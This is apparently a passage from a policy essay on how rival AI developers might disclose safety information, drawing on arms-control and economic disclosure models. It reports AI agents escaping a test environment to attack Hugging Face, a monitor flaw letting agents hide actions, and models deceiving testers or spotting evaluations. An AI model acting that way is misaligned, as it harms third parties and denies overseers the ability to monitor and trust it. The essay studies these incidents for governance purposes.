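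The model of Armstrong and colleagues can illustrate the difference. Suppose the two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 learn that a disaster would be much worse than they had thought, so that they now rate a rival's success halfway between a disaster and their own victory. This is equivalent to reducing *e* to 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 33% to 19%. If they know each other's, it falls from 42% to 23%. In this example, two teams that know both the danger and each other's capability are therefore safer than two that know neither. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that states never become less careful when a disaster would be worse, whatever they know about their rivals. The effect also works in reverse, so evidence that a feared danger is small could encourage haste.

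*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the less hopeful conclusion that the fear of a rival deploying first, rather than the size of a possible catastrophe, determines whether each side waits or deploys its system. The size cancels out of the decision because, in the paper's model, a catastrophe would harm every side equally, whoever caused it. The crucial question is whether a developer can reduce the danger by its own actions. If it expects a rival to deploy the same flawed system next month, waiting may not prevent any harm. A warning is more useful if it comes with a precaution that a developer can take without falling behind, such as a fix for the training technique.

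## Can what safety requires be separated from what a rival can exploit?

Mediators, sealed hardware and clearing houses all depend on a developer being able to reveal what others need to know for safety while withholding what rivals could use against it. If this is possible, the designer of a disclosure scheme only has to work out which information falls into each category. Otherwise, every useful disclosure gives rivals something to exploit, and the case for silence becomes much stronger. States have faced the same problem in arms control for a century.

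### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let in enough inspectors to verify an arms agreement because inspectors who can tell whether a state is arming can often also see where it is weak. They start from a puzzle like Fearon's, which is that arms races waste money, so rivals should prefer an agreement to limit them. The usual explanation for the lack of agreements is that each side fears the other would cheat, but this doesn't explain why states don't remove that fear by allowing enough inspections.

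In one model of arms control, state B could arm in secret, and state A wants to prevent this. Monitoring must be good enough that B would expect cheating to leave it worse off, but it must not reveal so much that A would rather attack or outrace B than keep the agreement.

Suppose the dispute is worth *T* in total, and the two states will fight or race if they have no deal. Each year B can spend *c* on a secret weapon, which succeeds with probability *λ* and is then obvious to everyone. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. Conflict would be worth *N* to B once it had the weapon and *C* if it had neither the weapon nor inspectors on its soil. After B has admitted inspectors, conflict would be worth *W*<sub>A</sub> to A and *W*<sub>B</sub> to B, and would destroy the remainder, *S*. With all amounts discounted to the same date, a deal with inspections is possible if and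 only if

[*λ* + (1 − *λ*)*τ*]*S* ≥ *λ*(*N* − *W*<sub>B</sub>) − *c*, and

*W*<sub>A</sub> + *λN* + (1 − *λ*)*C* − *c* ≤ *T*.

The first condition deters B from cheating. Its left side is what the deal saves multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected, and its right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The second condition keeps both states in the deal. The deal must be worth at least as much to A as attacking with the help of what its inspectors have learned, and at least as much to B as expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

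For example, let *T* be 10 and let conflict destroy 1. Without inspections, conflict would be worth 5 to A and 4 to B. Trying to get the weapon lowers B's payoff by 0.4 and succeeds 20% of the time, in which case conflict would be worth 8 to B. If B expelled the inspectors and armed, it could expect 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.4 = 4.4. That leaves at most 5.6 for A, so B can admit only inspectors who would not raise A's value from attacking above 5.6.

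| Monitoring | Chance of detection | A's value from attacking | Is B deterred from cheating? | Will both keep the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own intelligence only | 10% | 5.0 | No (0.28 is less than 0.40) | No, B would cheat |
| Inspectors who count chips | 50% | 5.4 | Yes (0.60 is more than 0.48) | Yes |
| Inspectors who may go anywhere | 90% | 6.0 | Yes (0.92 is more than 0.60) | No, A would attack |

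The most thorough inspections are best at catching cheating, but they make a deal impossible. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors could learn only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Detection would not have to be certain, and neither side would have to trust the other. So in their theory, agreement depends on whether rivals can separate evidence of compliance from other secrets.

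### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. The Allies had supervised German aviation and land forces after 1918, and even the French accepted that this had worked. But Britain refused inspections at home. The Admiralty warned that some of its stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and ministers feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it if it learned of the shortages.

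A large data centre is like a battleship in that it takes a long time to build and satellites can see it. A model's capabilities are more like aircraft. The same model may serve civilian and military users, and an inspector may have to work where the developer keeps its methods to find out what the model can do. Coe and Vaynman similarly compare warships with cyber weapons.

Negotiators can sometimes separate the information that safety requires from the information a rival can exploit. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any Soviet missile site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such visits to its own factories. The two countries' 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted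 ones. Glaser, Barak and Goldston designed their warhead protocol to achieve the same kind of separation.

Soviet leaders also came to believe they had less to lose from inspections. They decided that their armed forces opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. A developer's lawyers and security staff may likewise overestimate the harm from a disclosure, especially if it would embarrass them.

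Coe and Vaynman chose cases from different periods, including the weapons inspections in Iraq, and in each they found officials who discussed the trade-off. This supports their theory, but officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can also cite security concerns. They calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. This shows how important the cases were, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented.

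### Advice that both sides can hear

Inspections can reveal more than the inspected state intended, but even a warning that contains only what defenders need can cause harm, because attackers may read it too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* proves a limit of this kind for AI systems that give advice. In the proof, a defender and an attacker play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI cannot tell which of them is asking, so both can see what it says. The attacker can solve any problem that the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. Under these assumptions, advice that always lets the defender work out her best strategy also always lets the attacker work out his.

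Suppose a defender can guard only one of two data centres. A successful attack would cause her a loss of 3 at the first and 1 at the second. Her best strategy is to guard the first three quarters of the time, which makes her expected loss 0.75 whichever one the attacker chooses. An attacker who learns this strategy can tell that both targets are worth considering. He then only has to find the probability *q* of attacking the first that makes her expected loss the same whichever one she guards. This requires 3*q* = 1 − *q*, so *q* is 1/4. He could solve a game this small without knowing her strategy, but in a game with thousands of options, finding a best strategy from scratch is probably much harder than deriving it from the opponent's.

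A defender who follows the advice still loses at most 0.75 on average, whatever the attacker knows. The attacker benefits because he makes fewer mistakes and can now expect to cause any defender, including one who ignores the advice, a loss of at least 0.75. Software warnings similarly protect the companies that install the fix and endanger those that don't. The theorem covers only advice that is perfect in every game, so it doesn't establish how much a cautious hint would reveal.

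A second example in the paper is about information instead of calculation. A treasure lies in one of two places with equal probability, and two players each choose where to look. If only one player chooses correctly, that player gets all of it. If both choose the same place, right or wrong, each gets a payoff of 1/2.

- **Neither knows where it is.** Each player expects 1/2.
- **Only the defender knows.** She always looks in the right place. Half the time the attacker does too and they share the treasure, and otherwise she gets all of it, so she expects 3/4.
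- **Both know.** They always share it, so the defender is back to 1/2.

Private advice is therefore worth an extra 1/4 to the defender, while public advice is worth nothing. A developer can sometimes keep advice private by encrypting it or vetting its recipients. AI companies already vet users when they give selected organisations early access to a powerful model. But an attacker may pose as a defender if the information is valuable enough.

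Public advice can sometimes help only the defender if it leaves something out. To adapt another of the paper's examples, suppose a software flaw is equally likely to be one of four kinds. Two kinds guarantee a win for a defender who knows which it is, and the other two do the same for an attacker. If neither side knows the kind, both have to guess, and each has a 1/2 chance of winning. If a coordinator publishes every flaw, the defender still wins only half the time. If it publishes only the kinds that favour her, she wins whenever it publishes and half the time when it doesn't, for an average of 3/4. The attacker can infer from the coordinator's silence that the flaw is one of the two kinds that favour him, but he can't tell which. However, even in some simple security games, no known method can efficiently compute the best policy for what to publish.

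The proofs apply to an AI adviser and carry over only partly to disclosures between rivals. Private channels help rival developers less, because the company that needs a warning is often the one that could exploit it. Vetting cannot keep out attackers if every recipient is both an attacker and a defender. But rivals also share some interests, which the games in these proofs exclude. News about the treasure can only shift a fixed amount from one player to the other, whereas news that a common training technique is dangerous could save both rivals from an accident. The impossibility result therefore applies much better to a weakness in one developer's security than to a danger that all developers share.

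### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state complies. In 2026 AI developers began trying something similar with *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September Dario Amodei proposed that they be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their editorial independence a few days later.

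Evaluators want this access because a test of a finished model can miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a developer's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the break-in supports its point.

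A pilot in July and August 2026 separated what evaluators saw from what they published. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive material, and the evaluators could not independently say what it had removed.

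OpenAI was sensible not to publish instructions for evading the monitors. But readers of the summary cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker, helped a competitor or merely embarrassed OpenAI. Even if the safety information can in principle be separated from the exploitable details, outsiders have to trust the developer to separate them.

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Its anonymous sources said both companies were still asking for strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new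 evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions, which they could not do after the pilot.

Another of the agency's sources, who knew about earlier dealings with the companies, said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, an evaluator might conclude that a model hides its intentions because of how the developer rewarded it during training. A reader would need details of the reward method to check that conclusion, and a competitor could use the same details to copy the method.

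A developer can also influence a report without deleting anything. METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and according to Reuters they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The two groups said that, apart from those redactions, the report lost nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgements about what to include.

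On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can choose which employees Apollo interviews. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article takes these terms from Apollo's announcement. In a 28 November commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam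 Altman, promised in September.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, the two companies still had to agree on what Faculty could see and how it would report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture.

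Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators would publicly confirm or refute. To check a claim that a developer's monitors cover every internal use of its models, an evaluator might need to read a great deal of source code, but could publish the verdict without revealing any of it. However, the developer chooses which claims to make, so they may not cover every danger.

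### Rivals who test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have also considered doing without a third party. They tested each other's models in 2025. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive the testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with dangerous requests. Each company learned about a fault in its own models that it might have missed or played down.

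Earlier in 2026 the companies and their lawyers discussed a binding agreement to repeat such tests. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* reports that each company would get access to the models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and that neither would keep the other's data.

Reports differ on what happened next. In September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the talks as ongoing. But the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, had a past-tense headline, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said the deal fell through after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan's article appeared on an investment site and is weak evidence by itself, though it is consistent with The Information's headline. None of these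 reports describes a signed agreement.

The proposed terms would have protected trade secrets fairly well, since a competitor can already buy access to a commercial model, but they would have excluded much of what worried people in 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation, so tests of released products would not have covered them. The companies nearly agreed on the models that were easiest to share, which is weak evidence of whether they could agree on the others.

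### Sorting five disclosures

Two published schemes help show where the line might fall. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) divide each dangerous capability into *precursory capabilities*, simpler skills that a model must have first. For example, a model must be able to reason about being supervised before it can deceive its developers under close supervision. They propose that developers report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as they find it. The institute would protect the information more strictly as a model approached the full capability, and could classify it if necessary.

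Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should share with their counterparts abroad. For each item, she asks whether it might be a company's property and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. Testing standards and incident definitions raise neither concern, so she would share them by default. Detailed test methods are a less clear case because they can teach someone how to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. She would generally withhold model weights, detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers, and test results for unreleased models.

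The two schemes differ most over test results from unreleased models. Pistillo and Stix want institutes in different countries to exchange these results early so governments have time to prepare, provided the recipient can keep them secure. Thurnherr fears that a leak would help competitors and make developers less willing to cooperate. Neither scheme is based on measurements of how often such leaks occur or how much harm they do.

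Neither was designed for disclosures between rival developers, but their criteria suggest an order for five examples, from the easiest to separate to the hardest:

| Disclosure | What others need for safety | What a rival could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| A model has crossed an agreed danger threshold | The result | No method, but it learns how far the developer has got |
| A model can hide a goal from weak monitoring | The precursor and the test that found it | Clues about progress and promising research |
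| A model escaped from its test environment | The type of failure and the damage | Details of the developer's security, which a report can often omit |
| A training technique makes models disable their monitors | Usually the technique | The technique |
| An exploit defeats a safeguard that many developers use | Enough detail to reproduce and repair the fault | The exploit, until everyone has repaired it |

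Developers can sometimes move an item up this list by disclosing something else in its place. A developer that discovers a dangerous training technique could share a test for the resulting behaviour, so that others could check their own models without learning the technique. Those whose models failed the test might still have to find the cause themselves. Whoever discovers an exploit could distribute a fix first and the details later, although a skilled attacker may be able to work out the flaw from the fix.

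The threshold result is the easiest disclosure to separate from a developer's methods, but it still reveals the developer's position in the race. Leaving out technical details doesn't prevent this, because a rival deciding whether to hurry or how hard to bargain needs only the yes or no that the safety agreement requires. Announcing only that at least one developer has crossed the threshold could hide the leader in a large group, but if there are just two developers, one that hasn't crossed it would know that the other has.

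## Can a disclosure be checked, and does silence reveal anything?

If rivals can check whatever a developer discloses, they may not need a mediator or a clearing house. Every developer except the most dangerous one will want to prove that it isn't the worst, and rivals can assume the worst about any developer that stays silent. Economists call this argument *unravelling*, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. It requires *verifiable disclosure*, which means that a developer may stay silent, but the receiver can check whether anything it does disclose is true.

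### How silence unravels

Suppose a group of developers has agreed to delay each new model by one month per risk level, from one month at level 1 (the safest) to five months at level 5. All five levels are equally common. Each developer knows its own model's level and can prove it without expense or effort. If a developer says nothing, the others base its delay on the average level they expect among silent developers.

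1. If everyone stayed silent, the expected level would be 3 and each developer would wait three months. Developers at levels 1 and 2 can shorten their delay by proving their level.
2. That leaves levels 3, 4 and 5, with an average of 4. A developer at level 3 now saves a month by disclosing.
3. The average of levels 4 and 5 is 4.5, so a developer at level 4 saves half a month by disclosing.
4. Only level 5 remains, and its silence is as revealing as a report.

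Any developer that can follow this reasoning will disclose at the start, without having to go through the steps in real time. A developer at level 5 cannot reproduce a safer developer's proof, though it could make the same unverified claims.

*Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture notes on what company managers tell investors, gives two conditions for the result. Investors must know that the manager has information, and disclosure must cost nothing.

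The discloser must also know how its audience will react. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) concerns firms that are unsure what their audience wants. AI developers often have this problem because news of a powerful hacking model may impress investors, alarm regulators and make rivals hurry.

Finally, the discloser must gain something by being believed. Suppose a delay would cost a developer either $20 million or $80 million, with equal probability, and a rival that values the delay at $200 million can make one final offer to pay for it. If the developer proves its cost, the rival offers exactly that amount and the developer gains nothing. If the developer stays silent, the rival does best by offering $80 million, which the developer will accept whatever its cost. A developer whose cost is $20 million then makes $60 million by staying silent. A developer whose cost is $80 million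 breaks even either way, so it has no reason to provide proof, which would let the rival infer that silent developers have the lower cost.

### When disclosure has a price

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling can stop partway if disclosure itself harms the discloser. Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and a developer's payoff is the safety that others attribute to its model. Disclosing lowers that payoff by *c*, perhaps because the proof exposes part of a training method.

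Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the general condition for the safety threshold *T*, above which developers disclose and below which they stay silent. A developer exactly at *T* does equally well either way, so its payoff from disclosing, *T* − *c*, must equal the average safety of the models below *T*. If every safety value is equally likely, that average is *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*.

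If *c* is 0.2, the 40% of developers whose models have a safety below 0.4 stay silent, and the others rate those models at 0.2. A developer whose model has a safety of 0.3 knows that this rating is too low, but disclosure would leave it with only 0.1 (0.3 minus *c*). If *c* is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

Sealed hardware and confidentiality rules protect developers who disclose, which reduces *c* and makes silence more revealing. If they cut *c* to 0.05, only 10% of developers would stay silent, and the others would rate those silent developers at 0.05.

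Smith points out that a firm facing such costs would prefer to commit to never disclosing. Others judge developers correctly on average, so the average rating is 0.5 whatever the developers disclose. But with *c* at 0.2, 60% of developers disclose and lose 0.2 each, which reduces the average payoff to 0.38. Developers might therefore agree to keep quiet, although the public could lose information it needs.

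*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that a disclosure cost does not always stop the unravelling. When safety lies between 0 and 1, the silent developers become more alike as the safer ones disclose, until the safest of those remaining would gain less than *c* by disclosing. But if a few models could be vastly more dangerous than the rest, the safest silent developer may always be safer than the average silent one by more than *c*. Each developer in turn will then disclose, despite the cost, to distance itself from the extreme cases. This could apply to AI if rivals took seriously the chance that silence hides a catastrophic danger.

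Bertomeu and colleagues also let the cost of disclosure vary in ways only the discloser knows. A developer with a fairly safe model may then stay silent to protect an unusually valuable method, so silence is weaker evidence of danger. They tested their theory on companies' earnings forecasts and found many that contained bad news, which the classic models rule out. Their estimates suggest that disclosure costs are high on average and vary widely between firms. Investors can compare a forecast with actual earnings, but most claims about AI safety can't be checked this way.

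### When the silent party may know nothing

In 1985 Ronald Dye considered a receiver who cannot tell whether a silent party has any information. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a developer has not tested its model, that it cannot prove it hasn't, and that disclosure is free. Others must then rate a silent developer by averaging over developers with no result and developers hiding a bad one. Jiang calls this the "benefit of doubt".

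If safety is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the threshold in Dye's model is √*p*/(1 + √*p*). When *p* is 25%, the threshold is one third, so among 12 developers we would expect 3 to have no result, 3 to hide a result below one third and 6 to disclose. The 3 without a result have an average safety of 1/2 and the 3 hiding one average 1/6, so the others rate all 6 silent developers at 1/3. Even if only 4% of developers had no result, a sixth of those with one could still hide it.

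The model also helps explain Mulani and Whittlestone's worry that a reporting duty would discourage testing. With *p* at 25%, a developer that tests expects a rating of 5/9, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one, while a developer that doesn't test is rated 1/3. If the law made developers publish every result, only developers that hadn't tested would stay silent, and others would rate them 1/2. Testing would also lead to an average rating of 1/2, so a developer would skip the test if it cost anything. A reporting duty may therefore need a duty to test alongside it.

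Even when firms have a duty to report accidents, their silence is reassuring only if a firm that hides an accident is likely to be caught. *No news is good news*, a paper on disclosure under the threat of lawsuits, explains that if investors expected managers to reveal bad news at a certain time, they would reward those who said nothing. A firm with bad news could then get the same reward by staying silent.

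Test results also go out of date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) studies parties that each hold an accurate observation of something that keeps changing, where only the holder knows how old the observation is. Holders of fresh observations pay to prove the observation's age, and holders of stale ones stay silent. Proving that an observation is ten months old rather than eleven gains the holder very little, so any cost of proof prevents full disclosure. A developer that retrains its model every few weeks could similarly keep quoting an old safety test without giving its date.

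### Proving that a model can't do something

All these models assume that a party with good news can prove it. Whether an AI developer can do so depends on what counts as good news. A developer that wants to look strong can prove that its AI has a capability by demonstrating it once. For example, its rivals could supply a program with a hidden flaw and watch the AI find and exploit it.

A developer that wants to look harmless has to show that its model lacks a dangerous capability, but failed attempts are weak evidence of that. A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row. A criminal who made 1,000 attempts with that model would almost certainly succeed at least once.

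The calculation also assumes that the criminal uses the model the same way as the evaluator. The model may have failed because the evaluator gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, or because its safeguards were on. Someone who tries harder or trains the model further on the task may succeed. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often tell tests from ordinary use.

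Brundage notes that even a car's safety can be hard to verify, citing Volkswagen diesels that passed emissions tests in the laboratory but polluted far more on the road. An AI model is harder to judge than a car because people can use it for so many purposes.

This is a serious problem for unravelling, which begins when the safest developer proves how safe it is. If that developer can only list tests that found no dangerous capability, a more dangerous rival could produce the same list by testing less thoroughly, so no developer is under pressure to disclose to set itself apart from more dangerous ones. Silence about strength can be more revealing, because a developer that never demonstrates a hacking capability may well lack it, unless it has a reason to hide it, such as fear of sabotage.

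| Claim | What would prove it | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Our model can break into a well-defended system | One successful demonstration | The developer may be behind, or may be hiding its strength |
| Our model cannot do this | Nothing conclusive; failed tests are partial evidence | Very little |
| We tested this version last week | Dated records and a fingerprint of the model | The last test may be old |
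| None of our agents has attacked anyone | Complete logs and a way to trace every agent | The developer may be hiding an attack or may not know of one |

Zero-knowledge proofs can confirm a test result, but not that the test was hard enough. A developer could instead prove facts that are easier to check, such as how much computing power it used or whether its monitoring was switched on, though they are weaker evidence of what the model can do.

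Brundage suggests paying insiders to expose false claims, for example if a developer shows its auditors a different model from the one it uses. American financial regulators already pay for reports of fraud. A bounty would make lying riskier without requiring outsiders to test anything, but it would need rules to discourage informants from leaking trade secrets or inventing violations. It also wouldn't help if the developer mistakenly believed that its model was harmless.

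### What the incidents of 2026 show

The break-in at Hugging Face allows a rough test of these theories, because there is some evidence of what OpenAI knew and when. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that day, apparently unaware of its own part in it. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI then realised that its own agents were responsible.

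OpenAI said so publicly the next day. By then, people had been speculating about the attacker for days, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

OpenAI disclosed in its fuller August report that in late May an internal team had noticed models under test using a software flaw to reach the open internet, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The company conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

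Outside researchers later found more incidents they linked to OpenAI's agents, including activity on a disused German wiki and on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

The same story reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May and used them to probe the company's servers. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report had mentioned the theft of a user's credential, but researchers told Reuters that the probing seemed to go further than the report described.

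| When | Disclosure | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an attack by AI agents | Its own detection of the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Hugging Face's announcement, days of speculation and OpenAI's discovery on 20 July |
| August | OpenAI reveals that a team saw its models reach the internet in late May | A month of outside scrutiny |
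| After August | OpenAI acknowledges some further incidents | Public reports by outsiders |
| After August | OpenAI privately notifies Hugging Face of the probing in May | Wiedermann-Moeller's discovery |

OpenAI's statement of 21 July fits unravelling best. After Hugging Face blamed AI agents, suspicion fell on the few companies with models capable of such an attack, and silence became more damaging for all of them. But Hugging Face could probably have worked out who was responsible after the exchange on 20 July, so OpenAI may instead have expected exposure and preferred to announce the news itself.

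OpenAI's silence before 20 July fits Dye's model better, since a company can't disclose what it doesn't know. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' role in the RubyGems incident only when the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, discovered it. The theories of Grossman, Milgrom and Verrecchia all assume that the discloser knows its own secrets, which may not be true of a developer that runs thousands of agents.

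OpenAI knew in late May that its models had reached the internet, and the public learned of this about three months later. We can't tell from the delay alone whether the company withheld the news because it was embarrassing or the team didn't realise how serious it was.

It is also unclear why OpenAI included this admission in its August report, since in the simplest models a company publishes only news that improves its reputation. OpenAI may have feared lawsuits, and *No news is good news* says that the threat of lawsuits can lead managers to announce bad news early. OpenAI also knew that METR and Redwood Research were investigating the break-in and might report the same facts.

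Bad news from elsewhere can also bring disclosures forward. In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) study firms that can choose when to disclose news, where investors don't know whether a firm has any. Bad news about the market can make firms release their own information immediately, and good news slows them down. In the example with a threshold of one third, a developer whose result is 0.25 stays silent. If an accident elsewhere lowered the rating of silent developers to 0.2, that developer would disclose. According to a summary of the paper for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, profit warnings cluster within an industry, but good news does not.

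We might therefore expect several AI developers to report incidents soon after a rival does. But a cluster of reports would not prove that developers had been hiding anything. After Hugging Face's announcement, any sensible developer would have searched its own logs, and some might have found attacks they hadn't known about. Their reports would then cluster because they had just discovered the attacks, even if none of them cared what others inferred from its silence.

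The record also leaves out every incident that a developer has successfully hidden. If unravelling worked perfectly, there would be no such incidents, but outsiders can't count them to check. To tell concealment from ignorance, an investigator would need the dates on which a developer learned of each incident and disclosed it. Embedded evaluators with access to internal logs could record both dates, and GovAI's recommended rules on preserving data would help later investigators establish them.

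## Does the protection last after the information is shared?

After a developer has truthfully disclosed a capability and let its rivals verify it, its protection depends on how others use the information. A mediator may have promised to keep it confidential, a regulator not to punish the developer, or a rival not to copy the capability. Every design except silence relies on such a promise. Whoever made the promise may gain by breaking it, and the developer cannot take the information back.

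### How one honest answer raises later demands

A receiver can also hurt the discloser without breaking any promise, by asking for more next time. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Soviet planners often raised a factory's target after it beat the old one, so managers learned to hold back output. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) analyses a planner who cannot commit to ignoring what it learns from a firm's results.

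Suppose a government pays a developer every year to run an extra set of safety tests. The tests cost the developer $2 million, but the government believes they cost $5 million and pays that much, so the developer keeps $3 million a year. If the developer reveals its true cost, the government will pay only $2 million from then on, and the developer will lose that $3 million a year.

The government could try to pay for honesty in advance. If the programme lasts six years, the developer can make $18 million by hiding its cost. The government would therefore have to pay it at least $20 million in the first year, to cover that year's $2 million in tests and match the $18 million. But a developer whose tests cost $5 million could also claim that they cost $2 million, collect the $20 million, spend $5 million on the first year's tests and then leave the programme with a profit of $15 million.

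Laffont and Tirole (1988) call this strategy "take the money and run" in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*. They prove that if a firm's cost can take any value within a range, no first-period contract will make every firm reveal its exact cost.

If a developer's costs can only be low or high, the government can find out which they are by demanding much more work at the start. It could offer $30 million for six times the usual tests in the first year. A low-cost developer would spend $12 million and keep $18 million, as much as it could make by hiding its low costs. A high-cost developer would spend the whole $30 million, so it would gain nothing by pretending its costs were low. But the government would spend $40 million over six years instead of $30 million, and it would get more than half of the tests in the first year, whether or not it needed them then.

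The ratchet effect would disappear if the government could bind itself to keep paying $5 million whatever it learned. Learning the true cost would then save it no money, though it might use the information in other ways, such as advising other developers on cheaper tests. Some private firms have made a similar promise. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer that pays many of its workers by the piece, has a long-standing policy of not cutting a piece rate just because workers earn a lot from it.

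*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which productive workers often held back their output when they were tied to one employer. Competition between employers or between workers almost eliminated this. An AI developer dealing with its own government is closer to the tied worker, because it cannot easily move to another country to escape a regulator that has learned too much.

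Rivals can also use the information to demand more. If a developer admits that a three-month pause did it little harm, it can expect rivals to ask for six months next time. This may be harder to prevent than copying, because rivals need no secret method to ask for more, and asking breaks no agreement.

### The promises a mediator must keep

The mediator designed by Hörner and colleagues must keep two promises: to quit in some of the cases where both parties claim to be strong, and never to reveal what either party told it.

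A mediator who only wants peace will be tempted to break both. If the parties expect the mediator never to quit, weak parties will claim to be strong, and mediation may then work no better than direct talks.

A mediator who breaks the promise of silence can do just as much harm, even with good intentions. In the worked case, the mediator proposes an even split to 7 out of every 16 strong parties, of which 4 face a strong opponent and 3 a weak one. Suppose the mediator tells the 4 that their opponent is strong, to reassure them. The other 3, not having been told this, will conclude that their opponent is weak and fight. Even if everyone still reported honestly, conflict would rise from 12.5% of disputes to about 31%, above the 20% under the best direct talks.

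In the model of Hörner and colleagues, strong parties would refuse to take part if the arbitrator always imposed a peaceful settlement. To stop parties from lying about their strength, the arbitrator would have to give weak and strong ones the same average share. That share could not exceed 0.5, and a strong party expects 0.525 from fighting.

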